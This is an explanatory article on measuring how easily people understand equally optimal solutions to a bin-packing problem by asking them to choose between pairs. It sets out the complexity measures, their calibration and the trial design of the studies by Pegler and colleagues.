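# Measuring How Easy Algorithmic Solutions Are to Understand by Asking People to Compare Two

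## What is being measured, and why both solutions must be equally good

Pairwise comparison of solutions is a way of measuring how easily people can understand the output of an optimisation algorithm, a program that searches for the best way to do something, such as sharing patients among nurses or loading goods into containers. A researcher shows a participant two answers to the same problem, both as good as any answer can be, and asks which is easier to understand. After many choices from many people, the researcher can look for what the chosen answers have in common. One reason to measure this is that people may distrust or ignore a correct answer they cannot understand. *EXALT* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining optimisation results, describes users who grow sceptical of optimal answers given without reasons. Even when the answer is a shortest route, users often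 doubt it and look for another.

### Problems, solutions and ties

An optimisation problem consists of decisions to make (variables), rules they must obey (constraints) and a score to make as high or as low as possible (the objective function). *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) sets out this standard vocabulary, and one of its test cases is planning a university degree. The variables record which subject a student takes in which semester, the constraints include prerequisites and credits, and the objective is to come as close as possible to the skills that a chosen job requires. An instance is one concrete case of a problem, with actual numbers. A solution gives every variable a value. An optimum is a solution that obeys all the constraints and scores at least as well as every other solution that does, so an instance can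 have several optima.

A small packing problem can have several optimal solutions. Suppose bins A, B and C hold 100, 60 and 40 units, and six items have sizes 60, 40, 40, 30, 20 and 10. The task is to pack as much total size as possible without overfilling a bin or splitting an item.

| Bin | Capacity | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 60 + 40 | 40 + 40 + 20 |
| B | 60 | 40 + 20 | 60 |
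| C | 40 | 30 + 10 | 30 + 10 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Both solutions are optimal because they fill all three bins, which hold 200 units in total. Swapping the 60 in A for the 40 and the 20 in B turns the first solution into the second. The objective counts only total size, so this swap, like any exchange of equal amounts, leaves the score unchanged. This instance has five optimal solutions if the two 40s count as interchangeable (the other three put a single 40 in C), and nine if they do not.

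Ties like these are common. *Learning To Dive In Branch And Bound* (2023) points out that many integer programs, which are problems whose variables take whole-number values, have strong symmetries and may therefore have multiple optimal solutions, particularly problems about arranging or selecting separate objects. *Multiplicity and Diversity* (2020) studies the full set of optimal solutions to the problem of dividing a network into groups.

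The packing example is an instance of the multiple subset sum problem. Caprara, Kellerer and Pferschy describe it, in *A ¾-approximation algorithm for multiple subset sum* (2003), as the variant of bin packing that fixes the number of bins and maximises the total weight inside them. (Classical bin packing asks instead for the fewest bins that will take everything.) Write $w_i$ for the capacity of bin $i$ and $z_j$ for the size of item $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if item $j$ goes into bin $i$ and 0 if it does not. With $m$ bins and $n$ items, the task is to choose the zeros and ones that make the total packed size $T$ as large as possible, where

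$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\,(x_{1j} + x_{2j} + \dots + x_{mj}).$$

The bracket is 1 for an item that sits in some bin and 0 for an item left out, so $T$ adds up the sizes of all packed items. Every bin $i$ and every item $j$ must also satisfy

$$z_1 x_{i1} + z_2 x_{i2} + \dots + z_n x_{in} \le w_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{1j} + x_{2j} + \dots + x_{mj} \le 1.$$

The first constraint keeps each bin within its capacity, and the second assigns each item to at most one bin. With three bins and six items, a solution is a grid of eighteen cells, each containing a zero or a one. Solutions 1 and 2 differ in six cells because three items change bins.

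*Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that used this problem. The team, from the University of Vienna and the Technical University of Darmstadt, chose it because its solutions can differ in structure but have identical scores, and because the task is simple enough to control. They recruited people online, showed them pairs of optimal solutions to instances with four to six bins and seven to nine items, and asked which was easier to understand. The first study, which ran from 28 August to 12 September 2024, was exploratory, and the team used it to refine their measures of a solution's structure. The second, which ran from 10 to 20 November 2025, was confirmatory and preregistered, meaning that the team filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. Each analysis included 73 participants, and nobody from the first study could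 take part in the second.

### Why the scores must match

Suppose a less careful researcher pairs Solution 2 with a packing that puts one item in each bin: 60 in A, 40 in B and 40 in C. That packing is about as easy to follow as a packing can be, but it wastes 60 units of space and leaves three items unpacked. A participant who picks Solution 2 may find it clearer, or may have seen that it packs more. One who picks the other packing may think its clarity is worth the lost space, or may not have noticed the loss. The researcher sees only the choice, so can't tell which reason was behind it.

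If the better solution in each pair also tends to be the tidier one, some of the effect of quality will show up in the analysis as an effect of tidiness. If the tidier one tends to be worse, the two effects work against each other and tidiness seems to matter less than it does. Adding participants would not fix either problem. When both solutions in every pair are optimal, they have the same score, so a difference in score cannot account for any choice.

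A researcher who kept the unequal pairs and corrected statistically for the score difference would have to make assumptions about how people trade score against clarity and whether they can see the score difference at all. The second assumption is doubtful. Pegler and colleagues cite work by Kyritsis and others on the travelling salesperson problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of points, as a sign that people may struggle to identify the optimal solution. If so, the quality a participant perceives can differ from the quality a computer calculates.

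Equal scores do not remove this difficulty, because someone who wrongly believes that Solution 1 packs more might choose it for that reason. The packing experiment displays the total packed size in the upper right corner, which should reduce such mistakes, though the number is easy to overlook there.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a similar requirement for machine learning in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They wanted tests of explanations to depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether or not the accompanying prediction is correct. In one of their tests, the binary forced choice, people see two explanations and must pick the better one. Participants have to ignore any visible error in a prediction when they judge its explanation, but two optimal solutions contain no such error.

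"Equally good" here means equal on the objective function, which may leave out things that people care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a mismatched objective, because the algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A warehouse worker might prefer Solution 2 because filling bin B takes a single lift, and the formula does not count lifts. Participants have few such reasons when they compare abstract blocks on a screen, so the claim of equal quality is easier to defend there than for a hospital rota, where people would have many. Comparing equally good solutions also cannot show how much lower a score people would accept for a clearer solution, which Pegler and colleagues leave to future work.

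### What "easier to understand" covers

Pegler and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean how well a person can understand and work with a machine-made solution. They credit this usage to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who define it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". That definition concerns what a system can offer, whereas the packing study is about what the user gets out of it. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for methods of explaining AI, gives the two ideas separate names. It defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can draw a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it. It also stresses that people interpret what they see through their own mental models, so two people may take different meanings from the same display. On that view, a researcher cannot judge interpretability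 from the packing alone and needs responses from a range of people.

*Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* (2025) defines a solution as explainable if it closely resembles solutions that people used in the past under similar circumstances, which a computer can check without asking any readers. This measures familiarity, which probably helps understanding but is a different property. If a depot had always packed its bins in the manner of Solution 2, that solution would count as explainable even if a new employee found it puzzling, and a cleaner arrangement would not count because it was new.

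Understanding a solution is also different from understanding why it is optimal. Someone who understands Solution 1 can tell which items share a bin, check that they fit, and perhaps rebuild the packing from memory. Solution 1 is optimal because the bins hold 200 and it packs 200. The same reason applies to Solution 2, so it cannot make either solution easier to understand than the other. Explaining why a packing is optimal takes longer when it leaves gaps. With a single bin of 100 and items of 70, 60 and 50, the best packing is the 70 alone, but a person can be sure of that only after checking that every pair of items overflows the bin.

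The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues deals with this second kind of understanding. When a user asks why the program recommended one course rather than another, the method adds the user's alternative as a constraint and finds a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together. A language model then writes the explanation from a structured version of that conflict. Such an explanation would tell a user little about why the program chose Solution 1 rather than Solution 2, because Solution 2 breaks no constraint and scores no worse.

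Liking a solution is also different from understanding it. A participant might like seeing the 60 alone in bin B without following Solution 2 any better. Pegler and colleagues asked about understanding in the packing study, but they concede that their design cannot fully separate interpretability from superficial preference.

The other half of the definition, working with a solution, suggests a different kind of test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of AI models, scores an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour. If people predict correctly with probability $p_1$ with the explanation and $p_0$ without it, the score is $p_1 - p_0$. This score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. A pairwise judgement records only people's opinions, and they may not work better with the solution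 they call easier.

### Why pairs and not ratings

People are asked to compare two solutions rather than give each one a mark out of ten. In MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, the MIT computer scientist Constantinos Daskalakis explains that people find it very hard to put a precise number on a single item and much easier to say which of two they like better. One person's 7 is another person's 5, and a person's own 7 may drift during a session. In a comparison, a habit of generous or harsh marking affects both solutions equally. The two solutions also share the same bins and items, so the difficulty of the instance largely cancels out, whereas a mark for one solution alone would depend on both how clear the packing is and how awkward the numbers are.

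The theory behind such comparisons dates from 1927 and the University of Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The first requirement, according to Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, is to specify what people are to judge, and it can be any attribute of which one specimen may have more or less than another. The same person, comparing the same two specimens on different days, does not always give the same answer. Thurstone therefore treated the impression that a specimen makes as something that fluctuates around a typical value, $S$, in a normal distribution. If the impressions of all specimens fluctuate independently and by the same amount, $\sigma$, the distance between two typical values is

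$$S_A - S_B = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,x_{AB},$$

where $x_{AB}$ is the point on the standard normal curve that has below it the share of judgements in favour of A. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because each comparison involves two fluctuating impressions. Suppose that 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than C. The normal curve turns these shares into 1.28 and 0.13, so the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C.

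Those percentages are Thurstone's illustration in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, which applied the idea to 266 students. They received 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs and underlined the more serious one in each, with instructions to make "a sort of guess" if the two seemed equal. Thurstone was measuring how serious the students judged the offences to be, not how much harm the offences do. The resulting scale could still be tested against the students' choices. Its values implied that 83% of them would judge seduction more serious than forgery, and 82% did. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed to these checks of internal consistency. Perceived clarity is the same sort of quantity, and there is no physical measurement to compare it with.

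A participant who prefers Solution 1 to Solution 2 gives the same answer whether both are obvious or both are baffling, so the comparison doesn't show how easy either one is to understand. MIT News also reports that Daskalakis and three colleagues presented a proof in April 2026 that comparing two items at a time cannot reveal correlations among preferences, such as whether people who favour one packing also tend to favour a certain other one. Rankings of three items by large numbers of people can reveal these correlations.

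## Turning structure into numbers

When someone chooses Solution 1 over Solution 2, researchers still don't know which difference between them mattered. The packings differ in where three items go, how many items share a bin and whether any item sits alone, and anyone who looks at the choices first can find some property that fits them. Pegler and colleagues fixed a short list of properties in advance. Each has a formula that turns a packing into a number, and a psychological reason to expect people to care about it. Researchers who compare mathematical formulas or puzzle explanations do the same with features suited to those. Pegler and colleagues predicted that people would tend to choose the solution with the lower number.

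The prediction that people prefer simpler things would have been too vague to test, because simplicity has several competing definitions. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* lists these definitions, along with many tasks in which psychologists have found a preference for simplicity, from perceptual estimation to causal explanation. One definition counts the unexplained causes that an explanation invokes, so it doesn't apply to a packing, which has no causes.

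The team chose three measures of complexity. Heuristic-related complexity is the distance between a packing and the one a simple rule would produce. Visual-order complexity is how far the displayed bins and items are from being sorted by size. Compositional complexity is how surprising the contents of the bins are under a chosen probability model. A fourth number, diagonal dissimilarity, is a control for visual appearance.

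### Distance from a simple rule

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that tends to give a decent answer without guaranteeing the best one. If a packing looks like the product of a familiar rule, a viewer can see at once how someone might have made it and has less left to explain. Some evidence suggests that people do pack by rule. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, studied people working on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that one container can carry. Their attempts shared features with computer algorithms, though the limits of human memory also affected them. The participants were making solutions, so it is a further assumption that people use such rules when they judge a finished one.

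The packing study uses a greedy rule, meaning one that takes the biggest available step each time and never goes back:

1. Start with the largest bin.
2. Put in the largest unpacked item that fits, and repeat until nothing more fits.
3. Move to the next largest bin and do the same.

In the running example (bins of 100, 60 and 40; items of 60, 40, 40, 30, 20 and 10), bin A takes the 60 and then a 40, which fills it. Bin B takes the other 40 and has no room for the 30, so it takes the 20. Bin C takes the 30 and the 10, which completes Solution 1.

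To compare a packing with this reference, the team draws each as a network, with a link between every packed item and its bin, and counts the links to add or delete to turn one network into the other. The same count comes from laying the two grids of zeros and ones on top of each other. If $x_{ij}$ is the entry for bin $i$ and item $j$ in the packing, and $g_{ij}$ the entry in the greedy packing, then

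$$HC = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_{ij} - g_{ij}|.$$

Solution 1 scores 0. Solution 2 has three items in different bins, which makes three links to delete and three to add, so it scores 6. Each item in a different bin adds 2 to the score, and each item that only one packing includes adds 1.

The greedy packing may not be optimal. With a single bin of capacity 100 and items of 70, 60 and 40, it includes only the 70, although the 60 and 40 together would fill the bin. The optimal packing therefore scores 3 rather than 0 (one link to delete and two to add). In such cases, the measure gives the distance from a packing that participants would be right to reject.

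Equal-sized items cause a smaller problem. Another optimal packing of the running example puts the 60 and a 40 in A, the 30, 20 and 10 in B, and the other 40 in C. Swapping the two 40s changes nothing that a viewer would care about. But the greedy rule breaks ties by the order in which the items were listed, so if the comparison also treats the two 40s as different items, the score is 6 or 8 depending on which 40 is in C. This would happen often, because the study draws item sizes from only twenty possible values. Before any screening, about 80% of instances with eight items contain at least two of the same size.

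The more serious doubt concerns the choice of rule. In Solution 2 the 60 fills bin B exactly, which many people will see as the most obvious move. Suppose someone first puts any item that exactly fills a bin into that bin, then packs the rest. The 60 goes into B, a 40 goes into C, and the remaining 40, 30, 20 and 10 fill A. This packing is also optimal, and its rule is about as short as the greedy one, but the packing's heuristic-related complexity is at least 10, the highest of the five optimal packings. A low score therefore means that a packing is close to what one particular rule produces, and a packing with a high score may still follow a different rule. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single greedy strategy and have yet to try other rules people might plausibly use.

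### What belongs to the solution and what belongs to the display

Research on perception is the reason for measuring visual order. When bins and items run from large to small, a viewer can summarise the arrangement as "largest first" instead of taking in each size separately.

The measure adapts Kendall's $\tau$, a statistic for how well a sequence follows an order. Take every pair of entries in the sequence, count the pairs that ascend, subtract the pairs that descend, and divide by the number of pairs. A fully ascending sequence has $\tau = 1$ and a fully descending one has $\tau = -1$. The study accepts either direction as orderly, so the disorder of a sequence $a$ is

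$$d(a) = 1 - \max\left(|\tau_{asc}(a)|,\ |\tau_{desc}(a)|\right).$$

The two versions of $\tau$ differ only in how they treat ties. Before computing them, the team adds a tiny amount to each entry (multiples of 0.00001), rising along the sequence in one version and falling in the other, so that two neighbouring 40s count as already in order. The score for a display with bin capacities $w$ and item sizes $z$ weights the two disorders by the number of bins $m$ and the number of items $n$:

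$$VC = \frac{m\,d(w) + n\,d(z)}{m+n}.$$

Suppose the screen shows the bins of the running example in the order 60, 100, 40, with the items sorted. Of the three pairs of bins, one ascends (60, 100) and two descend (60, 40 and 100, 40), so $\tau = -1/3$ and $d(w) = 2/3$. The items have no disorder, so the visual-order complexity is $(3 \times 2/3 + 6 \times 0)/9 = 2/9$, or about 0.22.

Swapping two neighbouring bins raises the score more than swapping two neighbouring items, even though items get more weight because there are more of them. If the bins are in order and two neighbouring items of different sizes change places, one of fifteen item pairs is out of order, which gives $d(z) = 2/15$ and a score of about 0.09. Swapping two neighbouring bins in a sorted row of three raises the score two and a half times as much. In the instances that participants saw, which had five bins and eight items,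 a swap of bins adds only 1.75 times as much as a swap of items.

The formula for visual-order complexity contains capacities and sizes but no $x_{ij}$, so the score doesn't depend on which item is in which bin, and a researcher could compute it before packing anything. The score describes the display. Solutions 1 and 2 have the same score whenever the screen shows their bins and items in the same order, and one solution has different scores in different orders. Pegler and colleagues list visual order among three "properties of solution structure" in summarising their results, but they also note that sorting the bins and items makes a display more orderly. Sorting doesn't change the solution, whereas lowering the heuristic-related complexity means choosing another one.

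Diagonal dissimilarity also depends on the display, but it takes the packing into account as well. When bins and items are both sorted from large to small, a greedy packing tends to put big items in the first bins and small items in the last, and the filled cells of its grid run roughly from the top left corner to the bottom right. People might like that look without noticing any rule. The team therefore constructs an artificial diagonal, which need not be a valid packing, and counts how many links separate it from the packing as displayed. With six items as rows and three bins as columns, the diagonal assigns the first two items to the first bin, the next two to the second and the last two to the third. Here are the scores for the running example, with the items sorted from large to small and the bins in three different orders:

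| Bins as displayed | Visual-order complexity, either solution | Heuristic-related complexity, Solutions 1 and 2 | Diagonal dissimilarity, Solutions 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 60, 40 | 0 | 0 and 6 | 4 and 8 |
| 60, 100, 40 | 2/9 | 0 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| 40, 60, 100 | 0 | 0 and 6 | 10 and 10 |

Solution 1 is more diagonal than the other solution in the sorted display but less diagonal when bins A and B are swapped. Its heuristic-related complexity stays at 0 because the greedy rule sorts the bins and items internally before packing. Displays like the one in the middle row make it possible to separate a preference for diagonals from a preference for rule-like packings, which would be much harder if every display were sorted.

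The bottom row also shows a limitation of the visual order measure. The formula treats the bins and items as separate sequences, so it gives a perfect 0 when the bins run from small to large and the items beside them run from large to small. A viewer may well find the opposite directions awkward.

### Surprise inside the bins

Compositional complexity is based on the idea that people can understand some bins faster than others. A viewer can see at a glance that a bin is nearly full or nearly empty, so a packing made of such bins should require less attention and memory. To quantify this, Pegler and colleagues imagine a random process that fills bins and score each bin by how surprising its contents would be if that process had filled it.

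Surprise here is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a surprise of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. For continuous quantities, a probability density replaces the probability. A density can exceed 1, so some surprises are negative, and only differences between solutions matter. The score of a bin is the sum of three terms, and the score of a packing is the average over its bins.

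The count term depends on $N$, the number of items in the bin. The model gives $N$ a geometric distribution, under which each further item multiplies the probability by the same factor:

$$\Pr(N) = p\,(1-p)^N.$$

The split term applies to bins with at least two items and depends on the shares $c_1, \dots, c_N$ of the packed size that the items take up. The shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for proportions that add up to 1, with a parameter $\alpha$. Even splits are the least surprising when $\alpha$ is above 1, and splits with one dominant item are less surprising when $\alpha$ is below 1. An optional correction removes the baseline probability of a perfectly even split. If that means subtracting its log-density, what remains of the term is

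$$(1-\alpha)\left[\ln(N c_1) + \dots + \ln(N c_N)\right].$$

The bracket is 0 for an even split and negative for any other.

The space term depends on the unused fraction of the bin. The model mixes two distributions in equal parts, one peaking at 0 (a full bin) and the other at 1 (an empty bin), so a half-full bin is the most surprising. The team considered three shapes for these distributions: a truncated normal, a truncated Laplace and the continuous Bernoulli, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. A parameter $\sigma$ controls how tightly the probability is concentrated at the two ends.

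Equating surprise with complexity is contested. Information theory supports it in one sense, because the most efficient code for the outcomes of a random process gives short descriptions to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes. But researchers dispute whether human perception works this way. Pinna and Conti wrote that the visual interpretation with the shortest description is also the most likely one. Van der Helm, in *Dubious Claims about Simplicity and Likelihood*, called this an extraordinary claim that had persisted in the literature for 25 years despite refutations. Pinna and Conti's reply, *On the Role of Contrast Polarity*, limits the claim to the conditions of their own study and adds that other scientists favour the equivalence. The dispute matters less for the packing study than the choice of random process, because a different process would make different bins surprising.

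### Two calibrations

Before each of the two studies, Pegler and colleagues chose $p$, $\alpha$, $\sigma$, the shape of the space term and whether to apply the correction. They fitted the three continuous parameters separately for all six combinations of shape and correction, and kept the best.

Before the exploratory study they had no choices to learn from, so they built a target from 145 optimal solutions they already had. For each solution they computed three simple indices: how much the number of items varies from bin to bin, how much room is left in a bin after its largest item, and an inverse measure of how full the bins are. They combined these into one score using principal-components analysis, which finds the weighted combination that varies most. They then chose the parameters that made compositional complexity correlate best with this score. The result was a truncated normal with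 the correction, $p = 0.977$, $\sigma = 0.103$ and $\alpha = 1.620$.

Before the confirmatory study, they fitted the model again, this time to the 1,664 choices from the exploratory study. They looked for the parameters that let the difference in compositional complexity alone best predict the four-level answers. This gave a continuous Bernoulli with the correction, $p = 0.043$, $\sigma = 0.426$ and $\alpha = 0.984$.

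The confirmatory study recruited new participants and fixed the measure's parameters before they took part. This avoided the circularity of testing the measure on the same people whose choices had been used to tune it. The second calibration still changes what a positive result would mean, because the three ingredients came from the theory, but the earlier participants' choices determined how much each one counts and in which direction.

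### What the count term can and cannot separate

The value of $p$ moved almost from one end of its range to the other, with a large effect on the count term. Taking the negative logarithm of the geometric distribution gives

$$-\ln \Pr(N) = -\ln p - N\ln(1-p),$$

which is a straight line in $N$. Each extra item in a bin adds $-\ln(1-p)$ to the bin's surprise. With $p = 0.977$ that is $-\ln 0.023$, or about 3.77 nats. With $p = 0.043$ it is $-\ln 0.957$, or about 0.044 nats, some 86 times less. The exploratory setting describes a process that leaves nearly every bin empty, with an average of 0.02 items per bin. The confirmatory setting describes one that puts an average of 22 items in each bin, when the largest instance in the study had nine items in total. Neither resembles the packings on the screen, so the model is best understood as a scoring device.

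Now average the count term over the $m$ bins of a packing. If the bins hold $N_1, \dots, N_m$ items and $K$ is their sum, the average is

$$-\ln p - \frac{K}{m}\ln(1-p).$$

The term no longer depends on how many items each individual bin holds. Two solutions to the same instance have the same bins, so the term can differ only if they pack different numbers of items. Solution 1 has two items in every bin, and Solution 2 has three, one and two. Both pack six items, so the count term is the same for any $p$.

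This follows from the choice of a geometric distribution. A Poisson distribution, another common model for counts, has a curved logarithm and would have made Solution 2 more surprising than Solution 1 by 0.14 nats per bin. The variation in counts between bins, one of the three indices behind the exploratory calibration, also separates the two solutions, and no value of $p$ could have reproduced that separation. If the 145 solutions came from instances with different ratios of items to bins, $p$ could still have improved the correlation, but only by matching differences between instances. Those differences cancel when a participant compares two solutions to the same instance.

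When some items are left out, optimal solutions can pack different numbers of items. For example, given items of sizes 60, 40, 30 and 10, a bin of capacity 100 can be filled with 60 and 40 or with 60, 30 and 10. The count term makes the three-item packing more complex than the two-item one by 3.77 nats under the exploratory calibration and by 0.044 nats under the confirmatory one. In an instance with four to six bins, averaging divides these differences by the number of bins.

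The other two terms also changed a good deal. These are the effects of three changes on the surprise of a single bin, taking $\sigma$ in the confirmatory version to be the continuous Bernoulli's own parameter:

| Change to one bin | Exploratory calibration | Confirmatory calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more item | +3.77 | +0.044 |
| Half full instead of full | +11.1 | +0.011 |
| Two items that split the load 90 to 10 instead of 50 to 50 | +0.63 | −0.016 |

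The three effects shrank by very different factors between the exploratory and confirmatory calibrations, and the effect of an uneven split changed sign. Shrinking them all by the same factor would not have affected the analysis, because it divides every difference in score by the standard deviation of such differences. Under the exploratory calibration, compositional complexity depends mostly on where the empty space is. For example, two items of 50 can be packed into two bins of 100 by putting both in one bin, which leaves one bin full and one empty, or by putting one in each, which leaves both half full. The second packing is 11.1 nats more complex under the exploratory calibration, but 0.011 nats more complex under the confirmatory one. Under the confirmatory calibration, an uneven split can have a larger effect than a half-full bin, and it makes the packing simpler.

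In Solutions 1 and 2 every bin is full and every item is packed, so their scores can differ only through the split term. The exploratory calibration gives them 6.306 and 6.303 nats, and the confirmatory one gives 3.2247 and 3.2248. The two are practically tied on this measure, although only one has a bin that a single item fills exactly.

This makes "simple composition", the team's everyday name for a low score, somewhat misleading. Pegler and colleagues say that, given appropriate parameter settings, low-scoring packings have few items per bin, bins that are nearly full or nearly empty, and items of similar size. But under any setting, the number of items per bin cannot distinguish two solutions that pack equally many items. The second calibration favours nearly full or nearly empty bins only slightly. It also counts similar sizes slightly against a packing, as the team's account of $\alpha$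 implies for any value below 1.

The figures for the split and the empty space depend on the reading of the formulas given above. The supplement describes the tuned parameters slightly differently, as a weight on unassigned space and a scaling factor on an entropy term, so the software might weight those two terms differently. The result for the count term depends only on the geometric distribution and the averaging over bins, both of which the paper states explicitly. If people choose solutions with lower compositional complexity, that does not show that they prefer bins with fewer items.

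## Generating the solutions and choosing the pairs

A study can detect the effect of a property only if the paired solutions differ in it. Pegler and colleagues therefore generated thousands of packing instances by computer, listed the optimal packings of each, and picked pairs from those lists.

### Listing the tied packings

The program ran 20,000 simulations. Each one drew a number of items (seven to nine) and a number of bins (four to six), and gave every item a size between 5 and 100 in steps of 5. It then drew a ratio of total item size to total capacity between 0.8 and 1.0, and divided the resulting capacity among the bins in steps of 10, giving each bin between 10 and 100. The study uses this ratio to measure difficulty. A higher ratio leaves less spare capacity, and at 1.0 the items all fit only if they fill every bin. The program rejected instances with an item too big for the largest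 bin or a bin too small for the smallest item.

A solver, CP-SAT, then found one optimal packing. To get another, the program added a constraint that excluded the packing just found and ran the solver again. Gurobi's *Different solutions from the pool Solutions*, a support page from a company that makes optimisation software, gives a standard form of such a constraint. If $S$ is the set of cells that contain a 1 in the packing already found, a new packing must satisfy

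$$\sum_{(i,j)\in S}(1-x_{ij}) + \sum_{(i,j)\notin S} x_{ij} \ge 1.$$

The left side counts the cells in which the new packing differs from the old one. It is 0 only for the old packing, so the constraint excludes only that packing. When Solution 1 is excluded, the left side is 6 for Solution 2, so Solution 2 stays available.

The program repeated this until the solver returned a packing with a lower total, or until it had 100 optimal packings. In the running example, the first nine runs would return the nine optimal packings, and the tenth would return one worth 190, which proves the list complete. *Multiplicity and Diversity* describes this approach as one full solve per optimum and mentions faster methods that reuse the search tree from the first solve, but speed hardly matters with at most nine items.

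The program then compared the contents of the bins and removed packings that differed from another only by a swap of equal-sized items, which would leave five of the nine. If only one packing remained, it discarded the instance, because there was nothing to compare that packing with. After all the filters, 13,269 of the 20,000 instances were left.

The limit of 100 applies before duplicates are removed, so when an instance has many equal items, many of the 100 packings can be copies. A list cut off at 100 might also lack the two packings that differ most, though every packing in it would still be optimal. *DiversiTree* (Ahanor, Medal and Trapp, 2022) reports that standard methods often produce lists with little variety when they stop before finding every near-optimal solution.

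A researcher could search directly for varied solutions. *Obtaining multiple solutions*, from the documentation of the modelling library CPMpy, shows how to search repeatedly for a solution that differs in as many values as possible from those already found. However, the number of differing cells is a poor guide to how different two solutions look to people, because just swapping the two 40s in Solution 1 changes four cells.

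### The 25 trials

Each participant judged 25 pairs:

| Kind of trial | Number | How the team chose the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme difference in heuristic-related complexity | 6 | From the top 10% of differences, two at each of three difficulty levels |
| Extreme difference in compositional complexity | 6 | The same, for the other measure |
| Random | 3 | At random, balanced by difficulty and size |
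| Reordered copies | 3 | The three random pairs again, with bins and items reshuffled in the first display, the second or both |
| One packing in two displays | 2 | A packing beside itself, with one display reshuffled |
| Catch | 2 | A packing beside an identical copy, from an easy instance |
| Coherence | 3 | Three packings of one instance, in every pairing |

The program drew the first 20 separately for each participant, but the catch and coherence trials were the same for everyone. For the coherence trials, the team looked for an instance of medium difficulty whose packings covered a wide and symmetrical range of compositional complexity, then took the packings with the lowest, median and highest scores.

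The main analysis of the confirmatory study used 1,668 judgements, 11 fewer than if all 73 participants had each contributed 23 non-catch trials. Up to 219 of these judgements were about the same three coherence pairs. If that one instance has a peculiarity that people like, it could affect all 73 participants, whereas a peculiarity in an individually drawn pair will usually affect few.

### What extreme pairs gain and cost

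A choice between two packings with the same heuristic-related complexity can't show whether people care about that complexity. Pairs that differ greatly in it are more informative. In a simple regression, doubling the spread of a predictor reduces the uncertainty of its estimated effect as much as quadrupling the number of judgements does. One person can make only so many careful comparisons in a sitting, so the team had good reason to devote twelve trials to extreme pairs.

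The drawback is that the size of the reported effects depends on the mix of trials. Pegler and colleagues divide each difference by its standard deviation across all trials, and report how much a change of one standard deviation alters the odds of a choice. Suppose that each extra link separating a packing from the greedy one lowers the odds of choosing it by 5%. If the standard deviation is 4 links, the reported effect is a reduction of about 19%. If more extreme pairs raise the standard deviation to 8 links, the reduction is about 34%, even though people are as sensitive to each link as before.

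The team had preregistered a different way of standardising the predictors. Switching to the final one changed the coefficients but not the test statistics or $p$-values. A ranking of properties by effect per standard deviation therefore depends partly on the design, so it can't be read as a ranking of what matters most to people.

Extreme pairs also differ from the pairs a user would get by asking a solver for any two optimal solutions. The random pairs are the relevant ones for predicting how often people would prefer one solution in such a pair, but each person saw only three.

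The two studies probably tested composition on different kinds of pairs, because the team recalibrated the composition measure between studies and used the current version to select the extreme trials.

### Where the evidence on visual order comes from

Visual-order complexity does not depend on the packing, so the two displays in a pair can differ in it only if the program reshuffles at least one of them. The program does this in five trials per person, which account for at most 365 of the 1,668 judgements. In one of the five, it reshuffles both displays, so their disorder may be similar.

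Two of the five show the same packing twice. Both sides have identical heuristic-related and compositional complexity, so these trials isolate the effect of the display, but they can't show a preference for one solution over another. Participants could press a button to report duplicate solutions, which removed the trial from the analysis. The remaining judgements come from people who either didn't notice that the packings were the same or didn't report it.

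For each of the three reordered copies, the participant also judges the same two packings without the reordering, so the team can compare the two answers. A changed answer may be due to the new order, though people also change their minds for no visible reason.

The zeros also lower the standard deviation. If 18 of 23 differences are zero, the standard deviation across all trials is a little under half the typical difference in the other five. In the confirmatory study, a one-standard-deviation increase in visual disorder lowered the odds of choosing the more disordered display by 31%, the largest of the three reductions. If the team had reshuffled displays in every trial to the same typical extent, the standard deviation would have been about twice as large, and the same sensitivity to disorder would have appeared as a reduction of about 55%.

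### Properties that vary together

Two properties are confounded if they change together, so that a preference for one looks like a preference for the other. For example, if the more greedy-like packing in every pair were also the more diagonal one, no analysis could show whether people preferred greedy-like packings or diagonal ones.

The diagonal control addresses this by entering the same regression as the three complexity measures. The estimated effect of heuristic-related complexity is then the effect for pairs that differ in closeness to the greedy rule but look equally diagonal. In the exploratory study, the control had its own effect, with one standard deviation of diagonal dissimilarity lowering the odds by 19%. In the confirmatory study, the estimated reduction was only 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 14% reduction to a 9% increase, so a weak preference for diagonals remains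 possible. Heuristic-related complexity predicted choices in both studies with the control included, which is good evidence that the diagonal look does not explain its effect.

The control works only if the predictors are not too closely correlated. The largest correlation between any two predictors was 0.33 in the exploratory study and 0.38 in the confirmatory one. Two predictors with a correlation of 0.38 share about 14% of their variance. If they were the only predictors, this would widen the uncertainty of each estimate by only about 8%.

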